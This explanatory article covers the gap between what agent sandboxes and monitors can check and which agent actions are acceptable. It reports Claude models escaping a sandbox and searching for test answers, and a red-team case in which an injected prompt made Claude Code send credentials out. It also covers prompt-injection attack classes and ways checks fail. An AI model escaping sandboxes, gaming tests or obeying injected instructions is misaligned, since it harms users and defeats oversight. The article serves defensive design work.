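# The gap between what agent sandboxes check and what AI agents do

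## What does a sandbox see when an agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer a prompt and then stop. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read files, run commands and install software on their users' computers. A mistake can destroy work or leak a password, so developers often confine the agent's commands in a sandbox, a mechanism that restricts which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach.

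Sandboxes are much older than agents, and they check low-level events, such as a program opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a server. But whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on other facts, like whose data it touches or whether the user wanted it. The semantic gap is the difference between the events a sandbox checks and the facts that determine whether an action is acceptable.

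Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes three sources of the harm that developers want to prevent. A careless or malicious user can direct the agent to do something harmful, such as running a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model can also act wrongly without being asked to. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Finally, an outside attacker can exploit the files, tools and network connections that the agent uses. Some of these attacks are conventional attacks on the software around the model. Others use prompt injection, text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Chhabra and colleagues call an injection direct when the malicious text is in the prompt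 itself, and indirect when it is in an outside source such as a web page or database.

Real cases do not always fit one category. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt. The prompt contained routine set-up steps and an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instruction, but a legitimate user submitted it, so a check for departures from the user's wishes would not have flagged it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic work in that situation, because they apply regardless of the reason for the action.

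### From a sentence to a deleted file

Suppose a folder contains a report, a spreadsheet and three `.tmp` files left behind by an editing program. A user starts a coding agent there and types "tidy up this project folder".

The model cannot delete anything, because all it produces is text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop. The harness sends the model the user's sentence and a list of available tools, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A structured request of this kind is a tool call. The model might begin with a call that lists the folder, and then make another that asks the harness to run this command:

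`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command searches the current folder and everything below it for names ending in `.tmp` and deletes each match. Anthropic uses the same command as an example of what a non-technical office worker should not have to judge. The harness can compare the text of the command with its permission rules, ask the user for approval, or run it without doing either.

If the harness runs it, the text goes to a shell, a program that reads commands and carries them out. Shells and Python are both interpreters, which take instructions as text. The shell splits the line into words, strips the quotation marks and starts the program `find` with those words as its arguments. A running program is a process, and the operating system gives each process its own memory. The `find` process reads the names in the folder. For each match, one after another, it starts a new process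 that runs `rm`, the standard program for deleting files.

None of these processes can change the disk directly. Each has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, `find` makes one system call to open a folder and another to read the names in it. Starting `rm` takes one call to create a process and another to load the program into it. Then `rm` typically calls `unlinkat` to remove a name from a folder. The kernel checks that the user's account may change the folder, then removes the name. Since `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, the harness returns an empty result, and the model outputs a message to the user that the folder is tidy.

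The table shows what information each layer along this path sees. A layer "sees" information if a rule at that layer could check it.

| Layer | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, and what the files are for | The exact command, unless the harness displays it |
| Model | The request, the file names, and any contents it has read | Contents it has not read, and facts the user did not mention |
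| Harness | The conversation and the text of the command | Which files the pattern will match, and what the programs do once they run |
| Shell | The words of the command line | The user's request |
| `find` and `rm` processes | The names in the folder, then one file name for each deletion | The request, and the importance of a file |
| Kernel | The process, its user account, the system call and the file's location | The request, and whether the user still needs the file |

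The kernel would receive the same sequence of calls even if one of the three files held the user's only copy of some interview notes, saved under a misleading name.

### What each mechanism checks

An enforcement point is the place between an instruction and its effect where a rule can stop an action. Seccomp, a Linux kernel feature, puts this point at the start of the system call. A process installs a small filter program, which the kernel runs each time that process, or any process it starts, makes a system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it with an error, kill the process or refer the decision to another program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter checks the number that identifies the call, the call's arguments and a little other metadata. It cannot follow pointers, so when an argument holds only the memory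 address of the data, the filter cannot read the data itself.

That restriction matters for the tidy-up because `rm` passes the file's name as a pointer. A seccomp filter can block `unlinkat`, but it cannot distinguish a leftover `.tmp` file from the report. Filters don't read names from memory because a hostile program could change the name after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It describes seccomp as a way to reduce the part of the kernel that a program can reach, and leaves rules about logical behaviour and information flow to other tools.

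Landlock, also part of Linux, can check where a file is. A Landlock rule names a folder and lists the rights that apply to everything below it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes reading, writing, creating, truncating and removing files as separate rights. A process can restrict itself without administrator privileges, but it can never lift the restriction, and every process it starts inherits it. A harness could therefore start the shell under a rule that permits writing in the project folder but forbids removing files, and the tidy-up command would fail at `unlinkat`. This rule would protect worthless files as well as valuable ones, and a program could still overwrite the report, since writing is a separate right. Landlock's network rules are coarser still, because they name a port and nearly every website uses the same one.

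The usual mechanism on a Mac is Seatbelt, which according to Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* is the informal name for a programming interface that restricts what a process can do. A macOS kernel extension enforces the rules. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, real policies block most operations and list the ones they permit, but developers find it hard to make the list tight. A typical process contains so much code, much of it from the operating system's own libraries, that its needs are difficult to predict. Seatbelt also cannot filter traffic by domain name, so its network rule in Codex is either on or off (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*).

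Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, restricts a command by controlling which parts of the system are visible to it. Arch Linux's manual page *BWRAP(1)* describes how it starts with an empty filesystem, to which the calling program adds the folders the command should have. It can also give the command a separate view of the machine's processes and network. Linux calls each such private view a namespace. A command cannot open a file that is absent from its namespace, whatever path it tries. Bubblewrap's documentation warns that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to the tool. For the tidy-up, those arguments have to make the project folder writable so that the agent can do its job. Bubblewrap does not distinguish between files inside that folder.

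A container packages a program with the software it needs and runs it in its own namespaces, often with a seccomp filter. Sekaran and Selajev note in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that a container still shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. A program that exploits a bug in that kernel can break out of the container. Two other mechanisms reduce this danger by giving the program a different kernel.

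The first is gVisor, which runs as an ordinary program on the host but acts as the kernel for programs inside the sandbox. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux system calls and never passes one through to the host. For example, when a process in the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. The Sentry has to make its own system calls to handle some requests, and a seccomp filter limits which ones it can make. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The drawback is limited compatibility, because a program inside the sandbox cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not reimplemented.

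A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete second operating system behind a boundary that the processor enforces. A program called a hypervisor manages traffic across that boundary. gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, though a resource-intensive one, because each needs its own share of memory and has to boot a full kernel.

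gVisor's *Security Model* says that gVisor is meant to add defence against the exploitation of kernel bugs. The tidy-up command uses access that somebody granted on purpose and exploits no bug. gVisor's introduction says that an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox still has all the access that the sandbox's configuration allows. Similarly, if a user shares the project folder with a virtual machine and permits changes, running `rm` on a file in that folder from inside the machine deletes the user's real file.

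Network traffic usually has its own enforcement point, the egress proxy, a server that everything leaving the sandbox must pass through. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sandboxed command on Linux runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. The harness points the command to a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the name of the requested server with an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuses all others. Programs that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, cannot connect. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can check the name of the server but not what the command sends there. An attacker with an account on an approved server can exploit this gap, as Anthropic learned from a case in Cowork, its agent for office work.

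File rules and network rules also depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) illustrates with two examples. An agent that can read a secret key and has open network access can send the key out. If the network is closed but file access is unrestricted, the agent can alter the system to gain network access.

### How products combine the mechanisms

Products for running agents combine several of these mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has network access turned off by default and typically limits the agent to the current workspace. On Linux it enforces these limits with bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp, and Vaughan adds that it keeps a project's version history read-only so the agent cannot rewrite it. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user.

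Anthropic has described its sandbox designs in more detail than is common. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the description because developers rarely document their sandboxing products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products. The description covers three products, and Anthropic chose the sandbox for each based on where the agent runs and who uses it.

In claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and Claude has no access to the user's disk. A user who wanted the tidy-up would have to upload the files, and Claude would then delete only the copies. This sandbox is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure, and each customer's data from other customers.

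Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and needs access to files and a shell to be of much use. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon paid less attention to the questions, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux. Commands inside it can read widely and write in the workspace, but have no network access unless the user allows it. Because the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, the harness can run most commands without asking. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal use, but this figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

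The sandbox also covers only part of what the agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, it is off by default, and once the user turns it on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under the harness's permission rules. So do local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect the agent to other data and services. The sandbox therefore applies to a file change if the model makes it with a shell command, but not if the model uses the editing tool. The harness evaluates a command before it runs, mainly from its text, while the operating system restricts the running process, whatever the text was.

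Several defaults favour convenience. A sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks them. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, unless an organisation has switched this option off. The user's settings determine who approves the request. The tidy-up command needs none of these exceptions because it deletes files in the workspace, where the sandbox permits changes. Under the automatic setting, Claude Code can therefore run it without asking.

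Cowork is for people who do general office work and may never have used a shell, so they cannot be expected to assess a command. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that does not rely on their approval, and ran the first version entirely inside a virtual machine. The machine contains only the folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings, while the user's credentials remain outside. In the first version, nothing outside the machine could grant an exception. Because the agent's loop also ran inside, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop out but kept running code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the machine still controls the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, and they now run on the host like other software that the user installs.

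Cowork can share a folder in three ways: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last setting would block the whole tidy-up and so prevent the loss of the interview notes in the variant above, but it cannot allow the agent to delete only the two useless files. The virtual machine also creates a problem for companies that monitor their computers for intrusions. Their monitoring software registers Cowork as a single process and cannot inspect what happens inside it, so administrators have to rely on event logs that they retrieve afterwards.

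Other developers use similar arrangements. Docker, known for its containers, now sells sandboxes for coding agents that are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (September 2026) reported a version that runs on Docker's servers, so users can move work there from their own machines.

In November 2026 the company Prime Radiant released three prototypes of what it calls external sandboxes. The agent runs on the user's computer, but its commands run on a separate Linux system that contains only the folders the user has chosen and can reach only the servers the user has allowed. If a server requires a secret key, a proxy adds the key to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds it. Willison (2026) explains in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that the developers considered putting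 the whole agent inside the sandbox. They decided against it because an agent inside the sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a boundary around the commands alone is easier to audit. The prototypes work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Their protection does not depend on any model's judgement, which Willison considers especially valuable for smaller models that make more mistakes. The user decides whether each folder is read-only or writable. In a writable project folder, the tidy-up command would delete all three files.

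## Why can a correct check still let a harmful action through?

When the tidy-up command deletes the interview notes along with the worthless files, the kernel has applied its rules correctly, because nothing the kernel checks distinguishes the notes from the other files.

This problem has a general form. Call one complete episode a run, and let it include facts that no computer records, such as what the user wanted. An enforcement point receives only part of a run, which is its view. Write V(r) for the view of run r. The rule takes the view as its input and returns a verdict, allow or block. If two runs r and s have the same view, they therefore get the same verdict, and if r is acceptable and s is not, the verdict is wrong for one of them. A policy divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A layer can enforce a policy exactly only if, for every pair of runs,

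V(r) = V(s) implies that r and s are both acceptable or both unacceptable.

When this condition holds, an error-free rule could in principle list the views that belong to acceptable runs. Otherwise, every rule at that layer makes mistakes, however careful its author. Replacing the rule with a more capable AI model does not help if the model receives the same view.

The same reasoning gives the smallest possible number of mistakes. Take a fixed collection of runs. For each view v, let a(v) be the number of acceptable runs with that view and u(v) the number of unacceptable ones. A rule that allows v misses u(v) harmful runs, and a rule that blocks v wrongly blocks a(v) harmless ones. The best result for that view is the smaller of the two numbers. Adding up over all views gives

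fewest possible mistakes = Σ min(a(v), u(v)).

Choosing at random does not improve on this. A rule that blocks v with probability q makes q·a(v) + (1 − q)·u(v) mistakes on average, which is never less than the smaller of a(v) and u(v). If a missed harm is worse than a wrongful block, one can weight each count by the severity of that mistake before taking the minimum.

### An invented example: 1,000 uploads

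In this invented example, an agent makes 1,000 uploads to one file-storage host that its network allowlist permits. The user wants 990 of them. In the other 10, the agent follows an attacker's instructions and uploads private files to the attacker's account. This makes it a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of the wrong party. The egress proxy checks only the host name, so all 1,000 uploads share one view, with a = 990 and u = 10.

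Suppose 1,000 uploads go to the same host, of which 990 are wanted and 10 are harmful. A rule that checks only the destination must allow them all or block them all. Allowing them makes the fewest mistakes, 10, so the rule is right 99% of the time but prevents none of the harm. Blocking the host would be better only if one harmful upload did more harm than 99 wanted uploads do good.

Suppose the proxy can also see which account each upload uses, and the wanted uploads all go to the company's account while the harmful ones all go to the attacker's. The single view then splits into two, one containing the 990 acceptable runs and the other containing the 10 harmful ones. A rule that permits only the company's account allows all the acceptable runs and blocks all the harmful ones.

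Adding other facts, such as the port, would not have helped. If every upload uses the same port, a rule that checks both host and port still makes at least 10 mistakes. The account helps only as far as it distinguishes wanted uploads from harmful ones. If three of the harmful uploads went to the company's own account, perhaps into a folder that outsiders can read, the proxy could not tell them apart from the 990 wanted ones, and the best rule would miss them. Checking the account also has a drawback, because the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and could then read everything else in it.

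*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a more general result for checks that run before an agent's tool calls. For any given information, a curve shows the lowest rate of wrongful blocks that any rule or combination of rules can achieve at each rate of misses. More detailed information never makes this curve worse. In the upload example, the curve for the host name alone is a straight line, so a rule that catches half of the harmful uploads must block at least half of the wanted ones. If the check can also see the account, it can catch every harmful upload without blocking any wanted ones.

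Ray also describes a way to set a check's threshold from labelled examples so that its average miss rate stays below a chosen limit, provided that future violations resemble the labelled ones. A check that blocks every action would satisfy this guarantee, so the guarantee means little without the rate of wrongful blocks. The curve also assumes that blocking one action does not change what the agent proposes next. But an agent whose upload is blocked may try another route, so tests on recorded runs in which nothing was blocked may not show how well the check will work in use.

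### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Each upload in the example involves a single decision, but agents act in sequences, and a monitor can keep a record of earlier steps. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows what any monitor can achieve by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way.

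One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. It allows everything until then, and afterwards it stops the program at the first attempt to send. This record lets the monitor take the sequence so far into account, so it can distinguish reading and then sending from sending and then reading, even though both runs contain the same events.

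Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing that follows can undo it. Rules about who may open which file are safety properties. The monitors can't enforce a guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource, because however long someone has waited, access might still come at the next step.

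A monitor also can't always tell from a program's system calls whether it has leaked information. Suppose one program reads a secret digit and sends it out, while another reads the digit but always sends a 7. When the secret is 7, both programs make the same system calls, but only the first leaks the secret. Whether a program leaks the secret depends on what it would have sent if the digit had been different, and a record of one run doesn't include that. A monitor can prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the secret, but it will then also block messages that have nothing to do with the secret.

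Even the stricter rule works only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warned that some may be hard to find. The paper also called operating system concepts a "coarse basis" for deciding how much access a program needs. Policies written in terms of files and processes therefore often only approximate what their authors want.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that checks on individual actions cannot determine whether an agent's overall behaviour still matches what its operators authorised. In a 300-step simulation, 72% of the agent's first 50 actions used low-risk tools for reading and querying, while 70% of its last 50 used tools for writing and sending. The check gave both periods the same verdict.

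The theorem assumes that a check considers each action separately, which Fernandez believes is true of every practical mechanism. Schneider's ban on sending after reading and a daily spending limit are both counterexamples. The simulation is also weak evidence, because the list of forbidden tools contained none that the agent could use. Only a limit on repeated delegation could have raised an alarm, and the agent never came close to reaching it.

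For a policy to be enforceable, it must be a safety property, and the monitor must also be able to stop violations. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three time units, because it can only observe that the deadline has passed, and shutting down the system does not stop time. Roughly, exact enforcement requires that every violation occur through an event that the monitor can prevent.

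Basin and colleagues also distinguish two requirements that together make enforcement exact. Soundness means that the monitor stops every run that breaks the policy, and transparency means that it never stops one that complies. In the upload example, blocking the host achieves only soundness, and allowing it achieves only transparency.

For agents, observing roughly means keeping a log, and preventing means using a sandbox. An administrator who reads Cowork's event logs may learn that the agent deleted a file, but by then the file is gone. Ray extends the theory to irreversible actions like this. For example, a check cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

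Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A check can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by adding up the amounts. It can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But a third rule, which forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, depends on a judgement about whether a text contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong.

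### The end-to-end argument

These results describe what a check can decide at a given layer, but not which layer a designer should choose. Saltzer, Reed and Clark considered that choice for computer networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), and argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A lower layer can provide a partial version, which may improve performance but does not replace the check at the ends.

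"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network, either disk, either computer's memory or a software bug can corrupt the data, so a perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers. The program therefore has to read the finished copy back from the second disk, calculate its checksum (a short number that depends on the contents) and compare it with the original's. This comparison also catches the network's errors.

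A case at MIT shows what can happen without the final check. Computers called gateways connected several local networks, and a checksum protected each packet of data on its way from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it copied inside its own memory, where no checksum applied. Although the checks between gateways worked as designed, the fault damaged part of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings by hand.

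Similarly, the kernel can verify that each deletion in the tidy-up command is permitted, but only the user knows what the files are for. Saltzer and colleagues mention bank audits, which can uncover a withdrawal from the wrong account. The bank's database would store that withdrawal as reliably as any other.

Low-level checks are still useful because they reduce how often the final check fails. If a network loses one message in 100, a file that takes 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and resending the whole file after each failure is slow. A sandbox can similarly reduce approval fatigue by leaving fewer decisions to the user.

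The analogy with file transfer is weaker in one respect, because the dangers there are accidents and the designers can rely on the application to run its own check. With an agent, an attacker may have misled the model that is supposed to do the checking. A limit at a lower level therefore does more than improve performance, since it still applies when the model fails. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) makes a similar allowance for encryption. Applications should encrypt their own messages, but a network that encrypts all traffic adds protection against a program that deliberately sends out information it should not. The paper presents its argument as a guideline, not an absolute rule.

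### What a check on tool calls misses

Moving the check up to the harness would add context that low-level checks lack, because the harness has the conversation and the text of each tool call. But a harmless run and a harmful one can look the same there too. Suppose a user wants a chart, and the model calls a charting tool with sensible inputs. In one run, the tool just draws the chart. In another, somebody has tampered with the tool's code, and it draws the same chart but also starts a second process that sends the user's files to a stranger. The harness receives the same request and result in both runs. A network rule could distinguish them, because only the second run opens a connection.

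*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on meaning alone are "bypassable", because a malicious tool can pass an inspection of its inputs and then do something else. It calls checks on system calls alone "semantically blind". For example, the system call to write a file is the same whether the agent reasoned soundly or acted on a false entry that an attacker planted in its memory. The paper supports these claims with examples, not measurements, and proposes a design that combines the two kinds of check.

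Running both checks side by side is not always enough. Schneider showed that independent monitors together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an action goes ahead whenever each monitor would allow it. In another invented example, an agent works for two clients, each with a storage account. The harness can check only whose file the agent is uploading, and the proxy can check only which account will receive it. Because both clients' files and both accounts are legitimate, neither check can block anything without stopping wanted work, and the first client's file can end up in the second client's account. A single rule that uses both the file's owner and the receiving account can prevent this.

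### How far three measures of harm disagree

Researchers who test agents also have to choose what to look at. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, tested agents on 600 synthetic attack tasks and scored harm in three ways. There are 100 tasks in each of six groups:

- direct prompt injection
- indirect prompt injection
- injection through the results that tools return
- planting false memories that affect later sessions
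- extracting protected information
- ambiguous requests that invite an unsafe guess

The researchers tested 12,000 combinations of task, model and instructions, using five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus) with four sets of instructions each.

The model receives a task and a description of its tools but cannot use them. The first score, semantic failure, measures whether its answer goes along with the attack, as judged by GPT-5.4. The second score comes from an audit of only the answers that go along with the attack, and records whether they contain evidence of harm, such as a planted secret or a commitment to a forbidden action.

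For the third score, the researchers reran a version of each task with working tools in a sandbox. Programs then checked for harmful results, such as a deleted file, a sent email or an altered memory. The researchers used the sandbox to measure harm, and the instructions described how the model should behave but did not restrict its tools. Each of the first four rows in the table covers 3,000 combinations.

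| Instructions added | Semantic failures | Failures with evidence of harm | Harm in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 504 | 124 |
| Short reminder before and after the task | 445 | 176 | 76 |
| Layered security rules | 272 | 119 | 76 |
| Long set of security rules | 277 | 160 | 71 |
| Total | 1,834 | 959 | 347 |

The rankings of rules and models depend on which score is used. The layered rules and the long rules led to almost the same number of semantic failures, but the long rules led to about a third more answers with evidence of harm and slightly less harm in the sandbox. Without added instructions, Qwen3.6-Plus had the second-highest rate of semantic failure (35.5%) and the second-lowest rate of sandbox harm (1.7%). Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rates of both (9.0% and 0.5%), and Kimi K2.5 had the highest (44.2% and 11.3%).

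The share of semantic failures that came with evidence of harm also varied with the type of attack. Without added instructions, it was 251 of 272 for planted memories and 15 of 80 for indirect prompt injection.

The labels appear fairly reliable. In a human review of 240 cases, reviewers' judgements matched the semantic label 90% of the time and the evidence label 91%. But the tasks are a stress test, so the results do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

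Overall, the semantic test result was almost useless for predicting harm in the sandbox. Sandbox runs caused harm in 2.9% of the cases that had passed the test and 3.1% of those that had failed. Tian and colleagues emphasise that 291 of the 347 cases of sandbox harm, or 84%, involved tasks on which the same model with the same instructions had passed. That share is close to what we would expect if passing were unrelated to harm, because 85% of all answers passed.

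This does not prove that the judge overlooked harm outside its view. The two tests used separate calls to the model with different prompts, and only one offered working tools, so the model may have behaved differently in each, as the researchers also warn. A direct test of the shared-view argument would apply both scores to the same run. The audit did examine answers that the judge had scored, and it found evidence of harm in only about half of the semantic failures. But it skipped every answer that had passed, so it could not have found harm that the judge missed.

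## What did earlier system-call sandboxes and container escapes teach?

Researchers were confining programs by checking their system calls decades before coding agents existed. In the mid-1990s, web browsers passed many downloaded files to separate programs called helper applications. One of these, Ghostscript, displayed documents written in PostScript, a full programming language. Older versions of Ghostscript let a malicious document start other programs or change the user's files. Its users had much the same problem as people whose agents read web pages, because a stranger could write the instructions the program followed.

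### How Janus judged system calls

In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) presented Janus, a tool that could confine untrusted programs without changing them. They assumed that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is restricted. It can run any computation in its own memory, but it needs system calls to affect anything else.

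Janus ran as a separate process and used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system. When the confined program made a system call that Janus was watching, Solaris paused the program and woke Janus. Janus read the call and its arguments, checked them against its rules, and either let the call continue or made it fail.

Janus always allowed some calls, such as `exit`, which ends a process, and always refused others, such as `mount`, which attaches a disk. For calls such as `open`, the decision depended on the arguments. For example, the configuration line `path allow read,write /tmp/*` let a program open files in the `/tmp` folder for reading or writing. Janus refused any call that no rule explicitly allowed.

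A successful `open` returns a number called a file descriptor, which the program then uses to read or write the file. Janus checked the `open` and let all later reads and writes through without checking them. This kept overhead low, and Ghostscript and a video player showed no significant slowdown in tests. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, and Goldberg and colleagues considered this small size a safety feature because reviewers could understand the code.

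In the sample policy, a helper application could write only in one sandbox folder. It could read a few shared files, and its only network connection went to the screen through a filter. A document viewer can work within those limits. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that Janus suited only programs that need few privileges. They expected web browsers, which need broad network access, to be harder to confine, and coding agents need even broader access than browsers do.

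### Why a system call means little by itself

System call interposition means checking system calls on their way to the kernel. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of notes for an operating systems course, attributes most of the technique's problems to the fact that a call does not contain all the information needed to judge it.

A pointer is a memory address. Whether the address 0x1234 is acceptable depends on what the program has stored there, which can change. A relative path such as `notes.txt` identifies a file only together with the process's working folder. Even a longer path can be ambiguous, because any folder in it might be a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. A file descriptor is a number in a table that the kernel keeps for each process, so descriptor 5 might be a text file in one process and a network connection in another.

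The first version of Janus lacked some of the information it needed to interpret paths, so it forbade the ambiguous cases. It did not let a program change its working folder, and the sample policy rejected any path containing `..`, the symbol for the folder above. Those rules also blocked harmless programs that changed folders.

For pointers, paths and descriptors, the kernel has the missing facts, so a better-placed check can obtain them.

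### Garfinkel's five classes of problem

Janus's developers rewrote it several times over the following years. In its later form, a module inside the Linux kernel intercepted system calls, and a process outside the kernel decided which ones to allow. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes the developers made and sorts them into five classes.

**Wrongly copied system semantics.** Janus kept its own record of facts that the kernel already had, and the two could disagree. One policy let a web server accept connections on port 80 over TCP but not UDP. To enforce it, Janus recorded the protocol of each socket, or network endpoint, when the program created it. But the programmers had overlooked a system call that makes an existing descriptor refer to a different socket. After such a call, Janus's record was out of date, and Janus could approve a connection that the policy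 forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and several other people had read it without noticing the error, which was discovered only during a rewrite years later. The fix was to get the socket's protocol from the kernel each time.

Janus also used its own code to work out which file a path referred to, and that code missed special cases. On Linux, for example, `/proc/self` leads to information about whichever process opens it, so Janus and the confined program would get different results from the same path. The developers replaced their code with a call to the kernel's own routine, made on behalf of the confined process. This also shortened the part of Janus that applied the policy by several hundred lines.

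Sandbox designers can overlook indirect paths, which let a program reach a resource without making the call that the sandbox guards. When a program crashes, the kernel may save its memory to a file, so a program forbidden to open files can still create one. One process can pass an open file descriptor to another, which then doesn't need to call `open`. A service outside the sandbox may also give the confined program information from files that the program cannot open.

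Garfinkel also considered two confined processes that can communicate with each other. One can read sensitive data and the other can access the network, but neither can do both. Each process obeys its own policy, yet together they can leak the data. The separate checks on the two clients' storage accounts had the same weakness. Garfinkel had no general solution for indirect paths beyond advising developers to identify every way processes can affect a resource, alone or together.

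**Race conditions.** Janus checked a call slightly before the kernel carried it out. If something changed in between, the kernel could perform an action that Janus had never approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The change might affect a file name in memory that two parts of a program share, a symbolic link on the disk, or the working folder from which a relative path starts. Seccomp filters avoid the problem with file names by not reading them.

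The later Janus instead copied such arguments into kernel memory, where the program could not alter them, before checking them. About a quarter of the kernel module's code was for this copying. Copying the arguments did not solve the problem for links and folders, because many processes can change the file system at once. Janus did not support programs with several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory.

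**Badly chosen subsets of the interface.** A sandbox usually permits some system calls and forbids others, but calls interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Garfinkel illustrates this with three attempts to make symbolic links safe:

- Forbidding new links to restricted files fails because dangerous links may already exist.
- Forbidding a program to create or rename any link fails because renaming a folder can change where a link inside it leads.
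- Refusing to open a file through a link fails because the available option covered only the last part of a path, and an earlier part could also be a link.

Garfinkel concluded that blocking calls could not solve the problem in general. One alternative was to make the program follow the path one folder at a time, so that Janus could check each step. Linux has since added an option, mentioned in the MIT notes, that refuses links anywhere in a path. It works because the kernel checks for links while following the path.

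**Side effects of refusing calls.** Refusing a system call can make a program more dangerous. Some programs start with administrator rights and then give them up by calling `setuid`. If a sandbox refuses this call and the program does not check whether it succeeded, the program keeps running with administrator rights. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD background services, and recommended allowing calls that only reduce a program's privileges, or stopping the program if the policy cannot allow them.

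Refusals can also keep a program from making progress. Solaris reported each refused call as "interrupted", and some programs retry interrupted calls. The first Janus therefore killed a program after 100 identical refusals in a row. Garfinkel preferred to give the program a private copy of the resource where possible, so that the call succeeds without affecting anything outside the sandbox.

### How Systrace and in-kernel checks responded

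*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) addressed most of these problems with a tool called Systrace. Systrace also combined a small part inside the kernel with an outside process that made the harder decisions. To prevent mismatches, the kernel part reported changes such as a process switching to another user account. If the outside process crashed, the kernel killed every program that process had been monitoring, so none could continue unconfined.

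Systrace dealt with both ambiguous names and race conditions. It converted each path into a full path without links, checked that path against the policy, and gave the kernel the checked version instead of the original. The program could not alter this copy, and the kernel did not follow any link that appeared afterwards. Each policy could also specify which error a refused call returned, which reduced the risk that the program would mishandle the refusal.

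Splitting Systrace between the kernel and an outside process slowed system calls. In Provos's measurements, a very simple call took 0.35 microseconds without Systrace and 0.46 when the kernel part could decide alone. When the kernel had to query the outside process, the call took 37.71 microseconds, more than 100 times the normal time. Systrace therefore let the kernel decide on frequent calls such as `read` without looking at their arguments.

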